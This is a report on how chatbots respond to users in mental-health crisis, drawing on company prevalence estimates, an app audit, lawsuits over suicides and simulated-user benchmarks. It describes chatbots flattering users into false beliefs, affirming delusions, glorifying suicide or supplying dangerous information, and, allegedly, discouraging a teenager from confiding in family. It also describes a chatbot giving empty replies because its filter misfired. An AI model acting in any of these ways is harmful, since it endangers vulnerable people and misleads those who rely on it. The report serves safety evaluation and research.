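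A fairer test would use two sets of raters. One would judge distress from the user's messages alone. The other would see only factual claims and Claude's replies to them, with the emotional details removed. Researchers could then compare conversations of similar length on the same subject.

The rates are also uncertain. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven measures. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But moderate and severe are only one level apart, and the headline rates count only severe cases, so a one-level error can change them. "Severe" also covers very different people. Under the instructions, it included anyone with suicidal thoughts, even passive ones, along with people who were almost completely isolated or had an active eating disorder. One in 300 is therefore much higher than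 the share of conversations in which someone was about to attempt suicide. Most conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability contained no explicit sign of self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

### Why user ratings can mislead developers

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment were rated positively more often than average. Ratings were below average when people seemed to have acted against their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings.

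People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and each rating covered a whole conversation, including any useful parts. Still, the finding fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which participants preferred a sycophantic chatbot. This matters because developers use people's ratings in training.

The researchers therefore tested whether a reward model would score disempowering replies higher, as users appeared to. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to select the best. On these prompts, the selection neither increased nor reduced disempowering replies by much.

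In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic could not determine why. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, for example, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The paper concludes that low-influence conduct should be limited when a person is in acute crisis, because their immediate safety should come before protecting their independence of judgement. A chatbot that only set out options for someone in immediate danger could delay the help they need.

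### OpenAI's estimates of weekly users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for users as well as messages. It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so the three figures cannot be added together.

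The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applies these shares to 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million people for suicide and 560,000 for psychosis or mania. The article describes the larger group as talking about suicidal ideation, but OpenAI's category was narrower and might not include someone who wrote that they sometimes wished not to wake up.

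OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when something is rare. If 1,500 in every million users really show signs of suicidal intent, a detector that finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest would flag about 2,500 people, around 1,000 of them false alarms. A detector that missed many people would instead undercount them. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases, but it did not publish the number of false alarms.

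Judging the replies is also difficult. Clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so any estimate of how often a chatbot responds badly depends partly on who judges the replies.

More than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If 0.15% of them still showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be at least 1.35 million people. But the users and the company's methods may have changed since October.

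### An audit of a mental health app

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI measured how often its chatbot failed to give a suicidal person a crisis referral. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors worked for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, which also funded some of a fifth author's research. The team randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

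Ash's chatbot can respond to risk by giving crisis resources in its reply, and a separate classifier can show them in a banner. To find failures, the researchers had an AI model check each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It flagged 800 conversations, of which the classifier had already caught 456. Clinical psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80, and the remaining three all involved self-harm.

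The researchers report this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800, but the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those conversations. If all 456 that the classifier caught involved real risk, the rate among conversations with real risk would be 3 in 536, or about 0.6%. If none of them did, it would be 3 in 80, or nearly 4%. The true rate is probably between the two, provided the AI model did not overlook other failures.

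To check for those, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had rated them. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude that undetected failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved any risk, so 0.5% could be about half of the risky ones. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

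The random sample also shows how common false alarms are. The AI model flagged 11 of the 600 conversations under the stricter threshold the researchers used in December, and only six of those involved real risk. The system was designed for this task and used on people who had come to a mental health app, whereas a general-purpose chatbot has to find rarer cases among messages on all kinds of subjects.

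One conversation shows why two safeguards can be better than one. A user had invented a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier did not trigger, but the chatbot interpreted the messages correctly and gave crisis resources.

The audit measured whether people received a crisis referral, which is only part of a good response. In one of the three failures, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact another person but did not give a helpline number. In another, the user later said in feedback that the urge to self-harm had passed after the conversation. A cold or careless reply could also have counted as a success if it gave the right number.

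The main figures, shown in the table, are not directly comparable. Someone who has 30 conversations in a week and mentions suicidal plans in one of them counts as one user in OpenAI's estimate but as only one conversation in 30 in a study like Anthropic's.

| Source | Unit | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma, McCain and colleagues | Claude conversations | Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
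| Sharma, McCain and colleagues | Claude conversations | Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users | Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users | Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
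| Stamatis and colleagues | Ash conversations | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, confirmed by clinicians | 1% (6 of 600) |

### Measuring what the chatbot does

Ratings of users' distress are uncertain and intrusive, and they cannot show whether a conversation did harm. In the Microsoft paper *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring only the chatbot's side of the conversation. They argue that psychological harm depends on the person and may take many conversations to develop, while a company can observe its chatbot's behaviour immediately and change it.

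They chose eight behaviours that could plausibly contribute to harm. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human past. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

The team generated about 47,000 AI replies, had language models label them, and used the labels to train a simple, cheap classifier. The classifier picks out suspicious replies, and a language model then checks only those. Judged against one person's labels, this system was right about 86% of the time when it flagged a behaviour, and it found about 76% of the cases, averaged across the eight behaviours. On a broad collection of ordinary chats, the classifier cut the number of language model checks by 97%, which would make it affordable to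 monitor a popular product continuously.

Akpinar and colleagues looked for patterns in 705 real conversations from a collection of chats linked to delusions, and did not treat a single flagged reply as evidence of harm. Once the chatbot had shown one of the behaviours they studied, it was roughly four to seven times as likely as usual to show the same one in its next reply. Encouraging users to violate someone's privacy was too rare to analyse. A company could therefore look for runs of such replies and investigate what triggered them.

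This approach avoids one weakness of the Claude study because nobody has to judge how vulnerable a user is. For the same reason, it cannot show whether distressed users receive worse replies or are more affected by them. The researchers have also not tested whether the eight behaviours predict how users fare. The list omits some of the most relevant mistakes. It includes promising unconditional agreement but leaves out agreeing with someone who says they are a burden, even though excessive agreement was the most common way that Claude distorted beliefs.

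### Individual deaths and what is known about them

In August 2025, the journalist Laura Reiley wrote in *The New York Times* about her daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, who had died by suicide earlier that year at 29. Sophie had confided for months in ChatGPT, which she had set up to act as a therapist called Harry. Her family found the conversations after her death. By Reiley's account, the chatbot encouraged Sophie to seek professional help and suggested ways to cope. Sophie was also seeing a human therapist but did not tell the therapist about her suicidal thoughts.

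Reiley argues that the chatbot made it easier for Sophie to hide how unwell she was, because Sophie could talk about her thoughts without anyone having to act on them. Reiley does not blame the chatbot for the death. Only the excerpts she chose are public, and nobody can know whether Sophie would otherwise have confided in a person. Even so, her account describes a risk that an audit of single replies would miss, because each reply could be kind and include sensible advice while the person's family and therapist remained unaware of the danger.

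Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court that August. They allege, in the Australian Psychological Society's summary, that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. According to the complaint, the chatbot gave Adam harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. His parents also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but did not stop the conversations.

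OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using it, and that he had violated the company's terms by getting around its safeguards. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders could not compare either side's account with the whole conversation. The case had not gone to trial by the end of 2025 but may have progressed since.

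Some of the claims on each side could be true together. A chatbot can refer a person to a helpline 100 times and still give them dangerous information or weaken their ties with their family. If that happened, counting referrals, as the Ash audit did, would make the conversations look safer than they were. OpenAI's point about earlier suicidal thoughts matters when a court considers what caused a death, but it matters less when designing a default, because people who have already thought about suicide are among those the default most needs to protect.

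A third case involved Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with companion chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, alleging that the product had drawn him into an intense emotional relationship and failed to protect him. The companies denied liability. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the chatbots contributed to Sewell's death.

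### What cases and rates can each show

A case can cover months of one person's conversations. Anthropic's researchers looked at conversations one at a time, so they could not have seen that someone had stopped mentioning friends or was getting the same reassurance every night. Families can also describe what happened outside those conversations, such as what the person told a therapist. These details can help developers discover how a default might fail. After reading about Sophie Rottenberg, for instance, a developer might check whether its chatbot ever asks users who else knows about their distress.

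Individual cases cannot show how common a failure is, or whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. They become public because someone died. A person who put off an attempt after talking to a chatbot has no reason to file a lawsuit, and may never tell anyone. More than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent on ChatGPT, so some users would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on them, or if it helped most of them. Families would then find conversations about suicide on these users' phones. Those conversations might contain serious mistakes, but their existence does not prove that the chatbot made the deaths more likely.

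Rates can show how many people a default reaches and whether a particular mistake is becoming more common. They also help protect against designing a chatbot around the few cases that make the news. But a low rate can hide severe harm, and none of the company figures show what happened to people after their conversations.

Companies could fill part of this gap by running a randomised rollout like the one suggested for teenagers, then asking adults who agreed to take part how they were some weeks later. Suicide is too rare for most such studies to measure, but companies could ask whether participants had told someone about their distress or contacted a service. Independent researchers would need access to the results, since nearly all the figures now available come from companies reporting on their own products.

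## Tests of chatbots with simulated users in distress

Researchers can test how chatbots respond to distress by using a simulated user, an AI model that plays a person, so that no real person is at risk. They can also give several chatbots the same crisis, which is impossible with a real person's crisis, and they don't need company records, which outsiders rarely see. In tests published in 2026, the newest general-purpose chatbots seldom encouraged suicide openly, while companion chatbots did far worse. The better models still tended to help with a worrying task despite signs of distress, or to recognise a crisis and then give incomplete help.

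### How a simulated test works

To test how a chatbot treats people like the person with the loan offer, researchers can start by writing a profile, ideally with clinicians. It might describe a man of 45 who lost his job last week, sleeps badly and thinks his family would manage better without him, but will say so only if asked. The profile also sets out how he talks and what he wants from the conversation.

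A language model receives the profile as its instructions and writes the man's first message. Software passes this message to the chatbot under test, returns the chatbot's reply to the model playing the man, and repeats the exchange for perhaps 10 or 20 turns. The researchers run each profile several times because a chatbot can give different answers to the same message.

They also need a rubric that lists and defines the behaviours to look for. Another model, the judge, reads the conversation and marks which behaviours appeared. Clinicians should mark some of the same conversations so that the researchers can check how closely the judge agrees with them.

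VERA-MH, a free test that anyone can run, follows this design and covers only suicidal thoughts. It measures whether a chatbot is safe, not whether it makes anyone feel better. Its developers asked experienced clinicians to rate conversations using the same rubric as the judge. This let the developers check whether the clinicians agreed with one another before treating their ratings as a standard.

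Earlier tests were simpler. In 2025, Ryan McBain and other researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. Clinicians had rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. None of the chatbots directly answered the riskiest questions, but they were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. Companies have since replaced those models, and single questions cannot show how a chatbot behaves ten messages into a conversation.

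### Requests for help with a task

The largest simulated test comes from Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results for 77 model versions released over roughly the previous two years. The models had more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and Transluce looked for 14 kinds of behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from their users' chats, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more lifelike.

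Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*. But most models were too willing to help with suicide-related fiction, farewell notes and similar requests, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Increasingly, models urged users to seek support and then, in the same reply, gave them what they had asked for.

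Such a reply is better than one that shows no concern. It would also pass any test that, like the audit of the Ash app, checks only for a crisis referral. Task requests are hard to judge because a novelist and a person in danger may ask for the same scene, and refusing every novelist also has drawbacks. The message about the loan poses a similar problem.

A smaller test had a similar result. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes 300 role plays that 50 clinicians designed for Mpathic, a company in Seattle. The leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the signs were subtle or emerged slowly.

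### Companion chatbots compared with general models

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports results for companion chatbots and general-purpose models on the same test, MIRROR-Eval. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. They wrote six profiles of simulated users, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each user appeared in two versions, one with thoughts of suicide but no plan and one with a plan.

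The researchers tested the public versions of eight chatbots, including three characters on Character.AI, with their usual personas and settings. Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, played the users for 20 turns, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged the conversations. The researchers kept 120 conversations for each chatbot, or 960 in all. The table shows how often a conversation contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

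| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The therapist character did slightly worse than the bullying character, so bullying does not explain the gap. Grok was about as harmful as the companion chatbots, despite being a general-purpose model. Even Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one harmful instance in 46.7% of conversations, although the rubric counts minimising someone's problem as harmful, as well as encouraging a plan.

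Companion chatbots became more dangerous when the simulated person had a suicide plan. In 170 of 240 such conversations, they glorified suicide, moved the person closer to acting or gave dangerous information. The Character.AI characters also seemed less likely to recognise the risk fully when there was a plan, but the scoring exaggerates this drop because a chatbot lost its top rating for recognition if it missed a single message about planning.

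Chatbots that recognised a crisis did not always reply safely. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but nearly as many contained five or more harmful instances. Across the general-purpose models, recognition and harm were only weakly related. Companion chatbots often listened without judging the person, but Liao and colleagues found that their coverage of crisis referrals was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose models.

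Six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions but did not check GPT-5.4's ratings of the conversations, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A general bias against role play in its ratings could have widened the gap, but the ratings would have to be badly wrong to account for all of it.

The pattern also holds for teenagers. Companion chatbots averaged 10.6 harmful instances per conversation with the adolescent profiles that had no plan, compared with 4.2 for general-purpose models. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots with simulated teenagers who had urgent health problems, including suicidal thoughts, and found that companion chatbots responded appropriately less often than general assistants did.

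### Incomplete referrals

Nix reported in TIME that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources (*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, October 2026). *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in research for the AI data company Scale AI, and the article is probably based on this research.

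Clinicians and crisis counsellors, not a model, wrote the user's messages in DistressBench's 718 conversations, nearly all of which have one or three user messages. For each conversation, they also revised and extended a model's draft list of what a good reply should do. This makes the test more specific than VERA-MH, which applies the same rubric to every conversation. Three judging models scored replies from 25 chatbots by majority vote.

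The median chatbot met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%. Chatbots seldom moralised or wrote anything harmful, but they were less good at giving useful help. The median chatbot met 70% of the criteria for practical resources and only 46% of those for de-escalation. Chatbots scored about the same whether a person was thinking about harm, planning it or acting on it.

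Chatbots that fully recognised a crisis still missed at least one step towards further help in 35.3% of conversations. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missing step and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The remaining 5.5% offered no route to help, which suggests that this happened in about 2% of all conversations where a chatbot fully recognised a crisis. Most of the other failures were generic or incomplete referrals. Some chatbots mentioned a source of help early on but left it out of the final reply, the only one the judges scored.

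These omissions seem to come from the models' defaults more than from a lack of ability. The researchers showed each of 22 models one of its own replies next to another that met a criterion the first had missed. When told the criterion, a model could nearly always identify the reply that met it. Otherwise, it usually chose its own. That choice may sometimes be right, because the clinicians' version may not be better for every person.

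Longer replies also scored higher, partly because they had room to meet more criteria. Muse Spark fell from first to seventh place after adjustment for length; its median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. Someone who is frightened or has not slept may not read a reply that long. Long replies full of claims were also the most persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so a developer who trained a chatbot to score well on this test might unintentionally increase its influence over users.

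One chatbot returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in about a third of conversations where the user became more agitated, but in fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide. Its filter seems to have reacted to the wrong signal. A test that rewards refusals would have counted every empty reply as a success.

### Warmth that reinforces a problem

A chatbot's kindness can harm users when it supports the thinking that keeps them unwell. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a depressed person who tells a chatbot they feel hopeless. The chatbot says it is understandable to want to withdraw from people. The person feels understood and withdraws further, and the chatbot sympathises again. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may likewise ask whether something is contaminated, feel better when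 reassured, and soon need to ask again.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots with a system called SIM-VAIL. Its 30 simulated user profiles each combined one of five vulnerabilities with one of six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The aims included winning agreement, getting permission for something risky and becoming closer to the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each profile in three conversations with each chatbot, giving 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A judging model scored how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10.

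Replies were most concerning when the simulated user had psychosis or mania, and least concerning when it had OCD. They also became more concerning as conversations went on. Some of that increase may come from the simulated user, which had instructions to draw out unsafe replies and could change its approach until it succeeded. Many real users also push for agreement, but few are trying to make the chatbot fail.

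The researchers also simulated mentally healthy adults with the same six aims, and the judge rated the chatbots' replies to them as less concerning. Because both groups had the same aims, vulnerability itself seems to affect the replies. The records of Claude conversations could not establish this. But the judge could see what the users had written, so signs of illness may have influenced its ratings, as they may have in the Claude study.

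When a chatbot's reply first scored 7 or more on a ten-point scale of how concerning it was, the researchers replaced it with a calmer version and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in an unchanged copy of the conversation. This improvement was modest, but it came from changing one message and did not clearly fade. Making the user's previous message calmer also made the chatbot's reply less concerning, which suggests that chatbots' replies depend partly on the user's tone.

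Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that reducing one risk could increase another. For example, making a chatbot more empathetic so that it stops going along with dangerous plans could also make users more dependent on it.

### Delusions and long histories

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Some people report that chatbots strengthened their delusions over weeks of conversation. A ten-turn test with an invented user cannot reproduce this, so *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real transcripts from 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically.

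The researchers cut the transcripts into stretches of up to 20 messages. They gave a model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They then returned to the original transcript for the following message, so the history never included the model's own earlier reply. This method shows how different models respond to the same real history, but not how the person would have reacted to a better answer. The researchers used 589 histories.

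Every model produced fewer delusional, sycophantic and harm-enabling replies than the original transcripts contained. But part of this apparent improvement arises because the researchers chose conversations that had gone wrong. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, and it too did much better when the researchers ran it again. The fair baseline for a newer model is therefore GPT-4o's new replies. Newer or larger models were not consistently better across all the behaviours.

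The rerun may also have looked safer because it left out features of the real product, such as memory of earlier conversations. Moore and colleagues warn that their test may underestimate how often these behaviours occur in use. GPT-5.4 also gave more delusional replies and was less likely to discourage violence when it was shown more of the earlier conversation.

Some models get worse with a longer conversation history, but others do not. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) reports that some models came to accept the user's delusional worldview. Safer models used the relationship they had built to help the user, and took responsibility for their earlier mistakes so that changing direction would not feel like a betrayal. A short test may therefore make some chatbots look safer than they are and others look less safe.

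In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of delusion and distress. They based 30 profiles on real case reports and simulated each person with and without a delusion. Both versions became more distressed on the same schedule over 16 turns, moving from casual conversation to thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others. Differences between the versions could therefore be attributed mainly to the delusion.

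When the simulated user was distressed but not delusional, all six models confirmed a false belief in fewer than 6% of replies. When the user was delusional, the share stayed below 5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but reached 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller models. The models detected distress about equally often in both cases, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct a delusional user to help. The problem grew as a model accepted more of the user's claims, and sympathy for the user's feelings did not seem to cause it.

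Instructing models to assess distress before replying did not solve the problem and could make it worse. Models were less likely to agree with delusions when they were instructed to look for them and given guidance on how to respond, but the weakest models often failed to recognise them.

### How well the tests reflect real use

Simulated users can be convincing in a short exchange. On average, 27 clinicians rated exchanges from SIM-VAIL 4.15 out of 5 for realism, and they called only 1% clearly artificial. But a set of plausible simulated users can still leave out many kinds of real users. For example, few profile writers would think of the private code that one Ash user invented. *SimAI* (2026) tested three models with 42 simulated users and found failures similar to those that experts had found through role play. It still recommends checking such results against experts and, where ethical,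 real conversations.

Judging models are another source of error. In SIM-VAIL, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with a clinician's, where 1 is perfect agreement, and two clinicians' ratings had a correlation of 0.41. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a single clinician, but neither was very reliable when rating a single turn. Rein and colleagues dropped their attempt to measure how replies changed from turn to turn because clinicians' ratings of individual turns agreed barely more than chance would predict. SIM-VAIL's finding that risk builds up depends on ratings of this kind, though averaging thousands of them removes much of the random error.

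A judge might also favour models from its own company. When Claude models played the users and judged the replies in SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02. Its average rose to 1.9 when GPT-5 took over both roles. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that Claude was still the safest, since the next best model had scored 3.02. But that score came from the test with Claude as judge, and they did not retest the other models with GPT-5, so the size of Claude's lead is uncertain.

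The chatbot in a test may also differ from the one people use. SIM-VAIL tested its models through developer APIs, without the filters, memory and system prompts of the consumer apps. Those features could make a chatbot safer or, like the companion personas, more dangerous. Transluce obtained special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study this difference. Products also change without notice. Liao and colleagues call their results a snapshot, and most of the models in SIM-VAIL already have successors.

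Failure rates in these tests are not estimates of how often chatbots fail in ordinary use, as the University of Oxford says of SIM-VAIL. Suppose a chatbot fails in 40% of simulated crises. If 1% of its real conversations involve a crisis and it fails at the same rate in them, those failures occur in 0.4% of all conversations. The rate in real crises could be lower, because most users are not trying to provoke a failure, or higher, because some people talk to a chatbot for months. The tests are more useful for comparing chatbots and checking whether a new version is better.

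These tests also provide little evidence about false alarms. Nearly all the simulated users are unwell or in danger, so a chatbot that gave everyone a helpline number would lose few points for it. OpenAI notes in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) that most tests focus on emergencies. It worked with more than 80 mental health experts on a test that also includes everyday stress and difficult relationships. Researchers could go further by having two simulated users, one suicidal and the other only tired, send the same message about a loan. They could then measure how often the chatbot finds out which user it is talking to, and whether the tired user still gets an answer about the loan.

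## Trials and guidelines from suicide prevention

Tests of chatbots usually reward safe wording and a helpline number. Both standards come from decades of suicide prevention work between people, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others. News coverage that describes a suicide method can lead to more deaths, asking people about suicide does not seem to harm them, and written safety plans probably prevent some attempts. Most people who call a helpline say it helped. But nobody knows how many people contact a helpline because they saw its number on a screen, and researchers have tested very little of this with a conversational AI.

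### How media guidelines arose

In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips reported that suicides in the United States rose after front-page newspaper stories about a suicide. He called this the Werther effect, after the hero of a Goethe novel, whose suicide some young readers were said to have imitated.

The best-known early guidelines come from Vienna. In the 1980s the city's newspapers covered one kind of suicide dramatically, and deaths of that kind became more common. In 1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention asked journalists to tone down their reports or leave the deaths out. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, 1998) reports that suicides and attempts of that kind fell by more than 80% between the first and second half of that year and then stayed low. The evidence comes from one city with fairly small numbers, and a sudden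 rise often reverses by itself, though numbers do not usually then stay low for years.

Later research covers many countries. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) reviewed 31 studies in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*. In the weeks after coverage of a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by 13% on average. When reports named the method, deaths by the same method rose by 30%. General reporting about suicide showed no clear link with later deaths. These were not randomized experiments, since nobody can randomly assign a country's news, but it is hard to think of another reason why deaths by one method would rise just after news reports named it.

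The guidelines that the World Health Organization and many charities now publish also advise journalists not to romanticise a death or explain it by a single cause, and to avoid words that add to stigma. This advice is sensible, but it rests mostly on expert agreement, because researchers have rarely been able to separate the effect of one phrase from that of the rest of the story.

No study has measured the effect of a chatbot describing a suicide method. The case for withholding such details seems at least as strong for chatbots as for newspapers, since a person who asks a chatbot may already be at risk. Evidence from outside media research also supports withholding them. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, cite systematic reviews which found that restricting access to the means of suicide is crucial to prevention, and they count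 access to information as part of access to means.

### Stories of coping

Some press coverage of suicide may help prevent it. In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010), Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues compared 497 Austrian press reports with suicide rates in the areas where people read them. Rates tended to fall after stories about someone who had thought of suicide but found another way to cope with a crisis. The researchers named this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to end his life when three boys remind him that he has other choices.

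Researchers have since tested such stories on volunteers in randomised trials. A 2022 review of these trials in *The Lancet Public Health*, also led by Niederkrotenthaler, found that the stories reduced suicidal thoughts by about a fifth of a standard deviation among people who were already somewhat vulnerable. The stories did not clearly make people more willing to seek help.

In 2017 the rapper Logic released a song named after the US suicide helpline's phone number, about a man who calls the helpline and gets through the night. During the 34 days when the song had the most public attention, the helpline received 6.9% more calls than expected, and there were 5.5% fewer suicides than expected among people aged 10 to 19. Another event in those weeks could explain the drop in suicides, but the rise in calls makes the song a plausible cause.

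In Frances (2025), *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, the psychologist Ursula Whiteside recommends that chatbots share real accounts of surviving suicidal thoughts, along with simple calming steps for the next ten minutes. This is expert opinion, and Whiteside runs a non-profit that publishes such accounts. A chatbot has no such experience of its own, so it would have to pass on a real person's story. Making one up would deceive someone in a crisis, and nobody has tested whether an invented story would help.

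### Asking about suicide

Gould, Marrocco and colleagues tested whether asking about suicide puts the idea into someone's head, as many people worry it will. For *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005), they randomly assigned 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Afterwards, 4.7% of the students who had been asked about suicide reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among students with symptoms of depression or a previous suicide attempt, those who had been asked seemed slightly less distressed.

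Reviews have reached the same conclusion. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies of adolescents and adults, none of which showed a significant increase in suicidal thoughts after participants were asked about suicide. A later meta-analysis, *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018), found that suicidal thoughts fell slightly after people answered such questions. Even a few thousand participants are too few to rule out harm in rare cases.

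This finding probably carries over to chatbots better than most. The students answered a questionnaire, so the result does not depend on a sympathetic or trained interviewer. The larger difference is that researchers who ask about suicide normally arrange for a clinician to follow up when someone answers yes, whereas a chatbot can only send another message.

### Public messages and private conversations

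Good practice for journalists differs from good practice for anyone talking to a suicidal person, as the table shows, though people often confuse the two. They differ because a journalist writes for thousands of strangers, a few of whom may be at risk, and cannot see how any of them react, while someone in a private conversation knows that the other person may be at risk and can ask what is wrong.

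| Subject | In a public message | In a private conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The word "suicide" | Use sparingly, and keep it out of headlines | Use plainly, so that the question is clear |
| Methods | Leave out | Never supply information, but ask whether the person has something dangerous within reach and help them put distance between themselves and it |
| Causes | Do not explain a death by one event | Listen to the reasons the person gives |
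| Helplines | Add to every story | Discuss whether the person would use one, and what might stop them |

If a chatbot handled the message about the loan the way a newspaper would, it might avoid the word "suicide" and offer a vague sentence about difficult feelings. If the person said that debt was making them want to die, it might reply that suicide never has a single cause. This is true and useful in an article about someone's death, but the person would probably feel that the chatbot had not listened.

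A chatbot talks with each user privately, but its default behavior reaches millions of people, as a newspaper does. Guidance for public communication therefore applies to the information it gives, especially about suicide methods, and guidance for private conversations applies to how it asks questions and listens.

### Safety planning

A safety plan tells a person what to do when suicidal thoughts return. Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the best-known version, in which a clinician and patient write six short lists together, usually in under an hour:

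1. Warning signs that a crisis is starting. For the person with the loan offer, this might be lying awake adding up debts.
2. Things the person can do alone to take their mind off the thoughts, such as going for a walk.
3. People and places that offer distraction, without any need to mention the crisis.
4. Friends or relatives whom the person can ask for help.
5. Professionals and services to contact, including a helpline.
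6. Ways to make the surroundings safer by putting dangerous things out of reach.

The person works through the lists in order, starting with what they can do alone and moving on if that does not work. In immediate danger, they go straight to the fifth list. A helpline number covers only part of one of the six steps.

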